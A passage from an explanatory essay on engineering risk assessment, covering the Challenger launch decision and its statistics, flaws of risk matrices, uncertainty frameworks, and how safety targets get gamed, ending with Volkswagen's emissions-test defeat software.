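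Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. This was the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight, and that flight had serious blow-by, but nobody had calculated it as a safe limit. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test device, not a real joint.

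McDonald said afterwards that he could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Because the engineers were asked for a launch temperature, they had offered one that was easy to attack. NASA would have found it much harder to answer the simpler point that nobody had fired a booster in such cold.

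Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

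The managers cited tests in which rings had still sealed with cuts 0.125 inches deep, a depth they took to be three times the worst erosion so far. But the worst erosion in a joint of this type was 0.053 inches, on the second shuttle flight, so the margin was about 2.4. More importantly, that margin was for burning through a ring that had already sealed, whereas the engineers were afraid that a cold ring would not seal in time.

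Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight, so a prediction that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

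Some participants deny that the burden of proof had moved. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the call was very much like a normal readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. But Lund's testimony is hard to dismiss, because he made the recommendation and then reversed it.

The commission put more weight on other causes. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had given in "to accommodate a major customer", and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. If the commission was right, Thiokol's managers might have overruled Boisjoly even if he had brought a good estimate of the risk.

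On the morning of the launch, a crew checking the pad for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, close to the joint that later failed. The crew did not report the reading because NASA had no launch rule about surface temperatures.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best-known account of why Boisjoly's evidence counted for so little. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that managers followed the standards they had always used and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Marshall's reviews demanded quantitative engineering arguments, and by that standard an engineer who could describe only black soot and a worrying tendency was offering an intuition. The Thiokol engineers belonged to the same culture and knew that their case fell short of its standard.

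Vaughan also coined the phrase "normalization of deviance". Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged rings, the people responsible grew more used to the damage and treated a little more of it as normal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for artificial intelligence from past disasters, describes the accident as a failure to bring together what different people knew about the risks.

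Some of the testimony fits Vaughan's account well. Boisjoly had taken his main chart, word for word, from a briefing to NASA headquarters the previous August, which had concluded that it was safe to keep flying. A manager who remembered that briefing would have seen the same chart used to support opposite conclusions five months apart. The engineers' main new argument was about temperature, on which they had the least data.

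Managers did not apply the demand for numbers evenly. They asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger of cold O-rings but did not require anyone to quantify the chance that a real joint would seal at 30°F. Mulloy knew of no full-size motor test below 40°F. If the lack of data had counted equally against both sides, the engineers would have won, because the usual rule was that a contractor had to show it was ready.

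### The flights without damage

A different reading of the accident is that the engineers needed more analysis. Before Challenger, seven flights had come back with erosion, blow-by or heat damage in the type of joint that later failed. Their ring temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and the commission found that managers had compared only flights with damage. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

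| Temperature of the rings | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The commission gives the second row as 3 out of 20, but this seems to include a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest about 1 time in 250. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

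Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo statistics handout, reproduces graphs with and without the undamaged flights. Without those flights, the points form a rough U, with the most damage at the two ends. Cherry wonders whether people would have seen the trend anyway if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

The graphs come from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who used the earlier flights to estimate the risk of launching in the cold. Their method was logistic regression, which relates a probability to another quantity, here the temperature *t*. If *p* is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary rings in these joints, the model is

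ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bt*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of damage, which can take any value, while *p* stays between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed damage most probable. For the 23 flights that Simonoff (1999) lists, *a* is about 5.085 and *b* is about −0.1156, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent.

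| Temperature | Chance of damage per ring | Expected damaged rings out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Seven flights with damaged rings had landed safely, so ring damage did not necessarily mean losing the shuttle. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the predicted temperature of Challenger's joints. Waiting until the joints were at 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

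The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) shows how to get from damage to disaster, in a worked example that multiplies probabilities along a path, as a fault tree does. At 31°F, a primary ring has a 95 per cent chance of erosion. Past flights suggest a 29.2 per cent chance that gas gets past an eroded ring, and then a 28.6 per cent chance that it erodes the secondary ring. If the secondary ring then fails with probability *x*, the chance of losing at least one of six joints is

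1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × *x*)⁶

No secondary ring had ever failed, so the flight record could not supply *x*. At 31°F, the estimated chance of disaster is 2 per cent if *x* is 5 per cent, and 39 per cent if *x* is 100 per cent. An *x* of about 29 per cent reproduces both 1989 estimates, 13 per cent at 31°F and 2 per cent at 60°F. The comparison between temperatures is much more certain than either estimate, because the colder launch is six or seven times as dangerous whatever the value of *x*.

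The 13 per cent estimate for 31°F also extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight, which was at 53°F. The National Academies' 90 per cent interval for the chance of erosion at 31°F runs from 50 to 100 per cent. In their calculation, temperature affects only the erosion of the primary ring, because the few cases of blow-by showed no clear effect of temperature on the later steps. Boisjoly's main fear was that cold would make both rings too slow to seal. If he was right, the true risk was probably higher than 13 per cent. His explanation of how rubber behaves also gave a reason to expect the trend to continue below 53°F, which the flight data alone could not do.

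Even this analysis would not have met the standard Lund felt he had to meet, which was proof that the motor wouldn't work. With a 13 per cent risk of disaster, the shuttle would probably have survived, so no honest calculation could have provided that proof. But a sevenfold increase in the risk to the seven crew members was an excellent reason to wait for warmer weather.

### Were the engineers' charts to blame?

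Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blames the engineers' presentation. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argues that they had the correct theory but failed to show the evidence for it. They sent 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and they left out 92 per cent of the temperatures. Tufte drew the missing graph and claimed that, if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

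Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph, because they knew the ring temperatures of only two earlier flights. The introduction to the 1989 paper suggests otherwise, describing a graph of all the damaged flights as important in the teleconference. The reply is more credible on this point, because Boisjoly, who co-wrote it, took part in the call, and the testimony describes an argument about two flights. He had an interest in defending the engineers, but the charts Tufte reproduces also give temperatures for only those two flights.

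Still, somebody could have obtained the data. On the afternoon before the launch, a colleague of McDonald's got the recent temperatures at the pad with one telephone call. Working out how cold the rings had been on 23 earlier flights would have taken longer, because their temperature depended on several days of weather, but NASA and Thiokol had a year to do it after the January 1985 flight. Tufte is right that the analysis was missing, but he seems wrong to blame mainly the engineers who had asked for the data.

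Robison and colleagues also object that Tufte plotted an index of damage, combining erosion, heating and blow-by, when the engineers were worried about blow-by. They are right that blow-by was the danger, but a graph of it would have weakened the engineers' case. According to the National Academies' data, blow-by had affected two joints of this type on a flight at 53°F, two on a flight at 75°F and none on any other flight. The two flights differed in the colour and extent of the soot, which Boisjoly had seen and tried to describe.

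They also object that Tufte mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. This is doubtful, because a National Academies table taken from the commission's report lists all these figures as joint temperatures.

No one can know whether Tufte's graph would have stopped the launch. It might have persuaded Hardy if he meant what he said about not accepting extra risk to save a few hours, but Thiokol's managers might have found another reason to agree to the launch if they were mainly trying to please their customer.

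Asking for data was reasonable, and the data would have supported Boisjoly. The mistake was to request it the night before the launch, from the engineers who wanted to wait, after months in which nobody had supplied the temperatures they had asked for. Poor analysis explains why the engineers had no figure, but the critics of measurement are right that it doesn't explain why the managers treated the lack of one as a reason to launch.

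### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's managers were much less demanding about their own numbers. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He observed that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes his conclusion that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

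The managers' figure did not come from the record of similar rockets. The National Academies put the long-run failure rate of mature solid rocket motors at 1 in 50, and the shuttle used two of them, which gives a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight. In a document that Feynman quotes, NASA set such records aside on the grounds that the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". The same document contrasts the numerical probabilities used for uncrewed rockets with the "engineering judgment" used for crewed ones. NASA therefore relied on judgement for the safety of the whole vehicle, yet asked Boisjoly to quantify one danger.

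The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, a rate of 1 in 67.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39 per cent. At the managers' rate, it was about one in a million.

Between the two accidents, the shuttle made 87 flights without losing a crew. Big Think asks whether this was due to better safety or luck. At a constant risk of 1 in 100, a run that long would happen about 42 per cent of the time, so the run is weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer.

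The run ended with Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to see whether it had a hole, but managers did not obtain them. The analysis of the possible damage relied partly on a computer model calibrated with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

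In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been in the unusual position of having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They could not show that the wing was damaged without pictures, and the managers saw no need for pictures because there was no evidence of damage.

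## What does a risk score leave out?

Engineers who can't calculate a probability can usually still say whether a failure is likely. Many organisations turn such judgements into scores with a risk matrix, a grid with a few levels of likelihood along one side and a few levels of severity along the other. The colour of each cell shows the risk, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Boisjoly could have filled one in without any data on cold O-rings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that organisations use matrices in areas ranging from highway construction to terrorism, but that little research has tested whether they improve decisions.

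### Ranks and quantities

The levels on a risk matrix are usually ranks. Krisper (2021) explains why this matters in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, using the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be a second behind the winner and an hour ahead of third place. A ratio scale, such as weight or probability, also has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Hospitals and carmakers score severity on ordinal scales, as do some researchers who grade the harmfulness of AI systems' answers.

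People often number the ranks and multiply them, which Stevens's rules don't allow. In Britain's National Risk Register, each level of likelihood is five times the one below, as Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues explain in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). Suppose that severity also rises fivefold at each level, and that the smallest risk on the grid has an expected loss of 1:

| Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Product of ranks | Expected loss |
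|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 625 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 625 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 625 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 125 |

The unlikely catastrophe, with ranks of 1 and 5, gets the lowest score, although its expected loss is five times that of the risk that scores 6. Adding the ranks would put these four risks in the right order, because each step up either scale multiplies the expected loss by the same amount. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds ranks. But Krisper points out that its scale for exposure to a hazard is ambiguous, because an engineer can count either how often a situation occurs or how long it lasts. In a borderline case, a lower score can halve the work of developing the product, which gives the engineer a reason to choose the reading that lowers the score.

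Failure mode and effects analysis, another common method, multiplies three ranks, each from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and how hard the fault is to detect. A potentially fatal fault that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a minor annoyance might score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Krisper asks whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. Detection helps if someone then repairs the fault, but easy detection lowers the score whether or not anyone does.

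Ranks are sometimes more useful than real quantities. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, gives the example of earthquakes. Seismologists once ranked them on a ten-level scale of intensity, using signs such as "general panic". Nobody could say that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9. Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 and its successor gave each earthquake a single number, and the later scale tied that number to the physics of the moving rock. The magnitude scales were a great scientific success, but one number per earthquake was little help in working out which districts needed stronger buildings. In this century, seismologists went back to collecting residents' reports of intensity.

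### When a matrix does worse than chance

A matrix can mislead even if both axes show real quantities. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above the line, medium if one is, and low if neither is. A risk with 0.49 on both axes is then rated lower than a risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10, although its product of likelihood and severity is larger (0.24 compared with 0.05).

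Cox showed that such reversals can be the rule. Suppose that more severe accidents are less likely, so that every risk lies on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

The product of the two is greatest in the middle, where both are 0.375, and falls towards zero at either end. Risks with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are low on the matrix, and their products range from 0.125 to 0.141. The other risks on the line are medium, and their products are below 0.125, so every medium risk is smaller than every low one. The same happens if we replace 0.75 with any number between 0.5 and 1.

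If the risks are spread evenly along the line and we pick two at random, they have different ratings in 4 cases out of 9, and the matrix puts them in the wrong order every time. In the other 5 cases they have the same rating, so we have to toss a coin. We would therefore identify the greater risk only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if we tossed a coin for every pair.

This result depends on likelihood falling as severity rises. If the two are independent and evenly spread, the same matrix gives the right order about 76 per cent of the time. Cox writes in the paper, as quoted by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be "very useful" when likelihood and severity rise together. Safety work tends to produce the opposite pattern because people try hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

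A coarse scale can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and the other of ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably belong in the top frequency band, which is too wide to separate a weekly event from one that happens 840 times a week. The ten-pound leak therefore gets the higher rating because each spill is larger, even though it loses only ten pounds a week and the other loses 52.5.

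Cox also worked out which colourings make sense, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his argument. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be greater than every risk in a green one, so a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, because likelihood has to fall as severity rises. The curve through the middle of a shared edge would cross both cells, leaving some green points above it and some red points below it.

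Cox adds two more rules. A small change should not turn a risk straight from green to red, and the red and green cells should be consistent with lines of equal risk. A 3 × 3 matrix can then have only one colour scheme, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else. According to JPT, an oil-industry journal, a review found inconsistently coloured matrices in most of the papers it covered.

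Following Cox's rules makes a risk matrix more logical, but not a good guide to disasters. A matrix that follows them gives green to everything in the lowest band of likelihood, however severe the harm. If that band covers every probability below a third, an explosion with a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone on site is green.

### Blood infections

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which met Cox's condition, but the matrix still put the real infections in broadly the right order. It ranked smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend. A more obvious fault was that the green cells contained risks that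 differed by a factor of a thousand.

The test also shows how hard it is to determine the right order. To calculate the true risks, Vatanpour and colleagues multiplied frequency by a severity value they chose themselves, such as 100,000 for HIV and 100 for Epstein-Barr virus. Nine in ten donors carried Epstein-Barr, so its risk came to 90, compared with 0.1 for HIV. Few doctors would agree that Epstein-Barr was 900 times as great a danger as HIV. Krisper wants to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, but these also require someone to choose severity values.

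### The discussion around the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices say the discussion matters more than the colour-coded rating. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning them, because filling one in can make staff discuss what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for communicating with non-specialists.

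The United Steelworkers, an American trade union, has a sensible way to use the risk matrix. Its safety classes teach people to use the matrix to decide which hazards to fix first, but never whether to fix them, according to a message from the union's Mike Wright quoted in *Validity of the risk matrix* (Monona, 2019). The classes leave out the numbers and also consider how easy each hazard is to correct. Wright (2019), in the same source, reports seeing too many accidents at sites where someone had manipulated a quantitative analysis, given the hazard a low priority and done nothing.

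Sutherland and colleagues tested whether matrices help people understand risks by giving 1,426 people in Britain either a matrix or a short text with the same information about floods. On questions about comparing risks, people with a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 and those with the text scored 7.2, a difference that chance could explain.

In a second experiment with 1,273 people, the researchers changed the labels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, and the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. Plain text with the new labels and a separate key did at least as well as the standard matrix with the same labels and key, averaging 10.9 against 10.3. So most of the improvement came from labels that showed the real size of the steps, and the grid added little.

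Colour can also distort decisions. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, found that people favoured changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. The bias was strongest among people good with numbers. These studies tested how individuals read a matrix, so they don't show whether people in a workshop have a better discussion when they fill one in than when they use a plain list of hazards.

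### Equal numbers, different dangers

Even a correctly calculated risk score can hide important differences. In the Canadian data, HIV and hepatitis G both have a risk score of 0.1. Hepatitis G was 10,000 times as common but had the lowest severity rating, whereas HIV was usually fatal at the time. The score also leaves out who bears the risk. People with haemophilia needed blood products regularly, so they were in far more danger than someone who had a single transfusion after an accident.

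Two equal probabilities can also be based on very different knowledge. Suppose two types of backup pump both have an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands. For type A, the estimate comes from 10 failures in 10,000 demands. For type B, it is an engineer's guess, given about as much weight as data from 100 demands. If each type then fails once in 10 new demands, the estimate rises to 1.1 in 1,000 for A but to 10 in 1,000 for B.

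This affects the risk even before any new data arrive. If a plant has two pumps of the same type and that type is worse than expected, both pumps are worse. Averaging over the possible failure rates with a standard beta distribution, the chance that both fail on a given demand is about 1 in 910,000 for type A and 1 in 92,000 for type B. The type B pair is about ten times as likely to fail because we know less about that type. Squaring 1 in 1,000 would give one in a million for both types.

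*Towards inclusive social appraisal* describes the Bayesian view that subjective probabilities can in principle represent gaps in knowledge. The pump example supports this view, because a full distribution for each failure rate shows the difference that the single figure leaves out. But using a distribution works only if the engineer can say roughly how reliable the guess is, and if everyone already knows that the danger is a failed pump.

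### Stirling's four states

Andy Stirling, who studies how governments use scientific advice, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts too often treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. He distinguishes four states of knowledge. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, these states depend on how much people know about the possible outcomes and their likelihoods.

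| State | Possible outcomes | Likelihoods | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Familiar types of road accident |
| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | Pilots failing to respond to MCAS in time |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | May be known | Whether a car that kills fewer people overall but more cyclists is safer |
| Ignorance | Unknown | Unknown | Damage to the ozone layer, before anyone suspected chemicals that seemed harmless |

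Stirling accepts that a probability is a good summary for road accidents, airline safety and familiar diseases. In the other states of knowledge, he wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations with the assumptions behind each. He cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy sources. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude, so a minister could use them to support almost any ranking of the sources. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that interested parties have strong incentives to choose the assumptions that produce the number they want.

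One objection is that someone still has to decide. A regulator who approves a chemical treats the danger as small enough, whether or not anyone writes down a probability. Stirling replies that decisions remain possible, and points to the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee publishes its members' disagreements and still sets a rate. But that committee settles the matter by voting, and a company that wants to delay a safety rule could cite published disagreements as an excuse.

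No list of interpretations can include an outcome that nobody has thought of. For this kind of ignorance, Stirling suggests asking how easily people could reverse a decision if it turned out badly. Regulators could have asked this about ozone-depleting chemicals even if they knew nothing about ozone. The answer would have been worrying, because many of these chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades.

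### Notes beside the number

Some researchers want to keep the number and attach a description of its quality. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP, whose letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the type B pump, the numeral would be 1 and the unit failures per 1,000 demands. The spread might be 0.1 to 10 and the assessment "low confidence". The pedigree describes where the figure came from, here one engineer's guess. Analysts usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, such as the quality of the data and the method. These scores are ranks, so averaging them repeats the mistake of treating ranks as quantities.

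Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, recommends rating the strength of knowledge behind each probability. Knowledge is weak if the analysis relies on strong simplifications, if data are missing or unreliable, if experts disagree, or if nobody understands the process well. A plant that only just meets a safety limit might then pass only if the knowledge is strong.

The European Food Safety Authority has a simpler approach. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, its assessors quantify as much of their uncertainty as they can and identify the rest separately.

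There seems to be little evidence that officials decide differently when a risk score comes with a note on the strength of the knowledge behind it. They may read the number and skip the note. A fair test would give two groups of officials the same probability, tell only one group that the knowledge behind it was weak, and compare their decisions.

### One more number

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose putting the context into the calculation. They start from a standard definition of risk as a set of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and consequences, and add a multiplier for "sociotechnical alignment", or STA:

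*R* = STA × {scenario, likelihood, consequences}

The multiplier measures how well the technology, its operators and the organisation work together. It is 1 if their alignment has no effect on the risk, below 1 if good alignment reduces it, and up to 2 if poor alignment increases it. A system must do well on all three parts to score below 1, so good software cannot make up for untrained operators.

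In one example, a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen uses an AI model to predict whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers could add a monitor for the model and a check on its input data, and a conventional analysis would normally count both as improvements. But Flehmig and colleagues point out that these additions also make the system more complicated, and that operators may not know what to do when the model and the monitor disagree.

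This is a good point, but a multiplier is a poor way to express it. A limit of 2 means that even the worst organisation can only double the risk. On the 737 MAX, raising the assumed share of pilots who would fail to respond from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 would multiply the expected crashes by 50. A single multiplier also changes the risk of every scenario by the same proportion, so it can't show which accident has become more likely. A manager can't tell from an STA of 1.3 whether to retrain the operators or redesign the alarm.

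The conventional method can represent the problem if the analyst thinks to include it. Suppose the model predicts 90 per cent of dangerous leaks and operators respond in time to 90 per cent of its warnings, so that together they deal with 81 per cent of the leaks. If the new monitor raises the prediction rate to 99 per cent, but confusing alarms reduce the response rate to 80 per cent, they deal with only 79 per cent. The calculation shows that the extra safeguard has made the system slightly worse because operators respond in time to a smaller share of the warnings.

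Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the usual equation can include such effects, but worry that analysts will neglect them. They also say they have not formally validated the multiplier or settled how to weight its parts. Their case study would be more useful as a set of questions for the analyst, such as who has trained the operators and what they should do when two alarms conflict. To find the 80 per cent response rate, someone would still have to watch operators at work or ask them what they do.

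## What happens when a safety measure becomes a target?

A score can mislead people even when nobody has tried to change it. Many organisations also tie bonuses, contracts or jobs to their safety figures, which gives people a reason to improve the figures whether or not safety improves.

Goodhart's law, the best-known warning about turning measures into targets, began as a joke. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account by the British economist Charles Goodhart, recalls a 1975 conference in Sydney. Central banks had been trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income, and in most countries the relationship broke down worst for the chosen measure. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it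 "for control purposes". He based the remark on limited observation and did not expect anyone to take it seriously. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, gave the law its familiar wording about measures and targets in 1997, according to McIntyre (2000).

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from evaluations of schools, police forces and social programmes. According to Campbell's law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect matters more for safety. A manager who leaves a broken wrist out of the injury log makes the record less accurate but the site no more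 dangerous, whereas moving people from valve inspections to looking for trip hazards may make the site itself more dangerous.

### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, seek to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores might neglect students' curiosity and writing to drill the skills on the test.

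A safety supervisor might face the same choice. Imagine one with two tasks: preventing minor injuries, which the company can count, and checking relief valves, where it can't observe the quality of the work. If the supervisor spends *m* hours a week on injuries and *u* hours on valves, let the work be worth

100 × √(*m* × *u*) dollars

to the company, so that it is worth nothing if either task gets no time. The supervisor will happily work 40 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are divided. Beyond 40 hours the work becomes tiring, and the cost to the supervisor of the last hour is $1 at 41 hours, $2 at 42, and so on.

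On a fixed wage, the company asks the supervisor to spend 20 hours a week on preventing injuries and 20 on valves, and gets $2,000 of value a week. It then adds a bonus that works out at $5 for each hour spent preventing injuries. Work on valves is just as tiring but earns no bonus, so the supervisor spends every hour on injuries and stops at 45 hours, when the effort of another hour would outweigh the $5. The company has its best injury figures ever, but the value of the work falls to zero.

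Even a $1 bonus would move all the hours. The result is this extreme because, in the model, the two tasks are perfectly interchangeable to the worker. Real supervisors have consciences and professional pride, so they would probably move only some of their time. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the bonus should be smaller the more the two tasks compete for effort, and larger if work on one makes the other easier. Transocean's bonuses, which gave little weight to preventing major accidents, created a similar incentive for its executives.

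Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest fixing this by putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. Two supervisors on fixed wages who each split their time would produce $4,000 of value. If one instead works only on injuries with the $5 bonus and the other checks valves for a fixed wage, the total rises to about $4,240, and the bonus can no longer draw anyone away from the valves.

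### Injuries that never reach the log

People can also lower an injury rate by recording fewer injuries. The psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues studied about 2,400 workers building a large semiconductor factory, comparing the injury logs that federal rules required their employers to keep with the injuries reported to the site's insurance programme. *Construction Workers’ Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes the study, which covered 37 companies. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* says that companies with a poor safety climate, roughly those where workers thought safety had a low priority, failed to report 81 per cent of eligible injuries, compared with 47 per cent for companies with a good climate.

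If a company of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, 19 would appear in the logs of the one with the poor safety climate and 53 in the logs of the other. A client who chose the contractor with the lower recorded rate would choose the one with the poor climate, even if it had more than twice as many injuries.

In *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, Probst and Graso (2013) surveyed 212 copper miners. On average, the miners remembered 2.84 accidents each but had reported only 0.49. Miners who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them. These figures depend on memory, and some of the accidents may have been too minor to count under official rules.

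None of this shows that targets cause the under-reporting. When Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 union construction workers, 36 said they had failed to report an injury. Of those, 26 said the injury was small, 9 feared that a contractor wouldn't hire them again, and only 5 wanted to keep a safety bonus. The response rate was 22 per cent, so these numbers are rough. In a larger survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, summarised in CPWR's *Topics in Construction Safety and Health*, reporting was 50 per cent less prevalent where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt, but it had little association with safety incentive programmes. On this evidence, punishment reduces reporting more than incentives do, and many workers would leave minor injuries unreported without either.

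Reclassification is harder to spot, because the injury stays in the records under a milder heading. An employer who gives an injured worker light duties instead of time off avoids recording a lost-time injury. Welch (2003) reports that in American construction between 1990 and 2000, cases with days away from work fell from 3.3 to 1.8 per 100 full-time workers, while cases with restricted work rose from 0.7 to 1.2. The first rate fell by 45 per cent, but the two combined fell by only 25 per cent, from 4.0 to 3.0. Relabelling could therefore explain at most a third of the fall in lost-time cases. Light duties may also be good for the worker, and the change does not prove manipulation.

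### Aiming for zero

Some companies set the target at zero, and large British building contractors put slogans such as "Mission Zero" on the hoardings around their sites. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) suggests that these programmes may make some workers more committed to safety, while others become detached because they think the goal is unattainable. For a large firm, it is unattainable in practice. A contractor with 5,000 workers and an excellent rate of 0.4 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year would average 20 injuries a year, with about a 1 in 500 million chance of having none. A manager at such a firm who must report zero next year would almost certainly have to change the records to do it.

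*UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) used four years of official British accident data to compare projects with and without zero policies. It tentatively found that serious and fatal accidents were slightly more likely on projects with them. Neucom's *zero harm safety management and safety differently* objects that the researchers sorted firms by whether they used any form of zero policy, without knowing what happened on their sites. The criticism is fair, and firms with zero policies may also take on more dangerous work. The study is weak evidence that zero targets cause serious accidents, but it also doesn't support using them.

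### Passing the test

Volkswagen's engineers made diesel cars behave differently during emissions tests, without changing the measurement itself. American regulators tested the cars on rollers in a laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, issued in September 2015, describes software that recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and atmospheric pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

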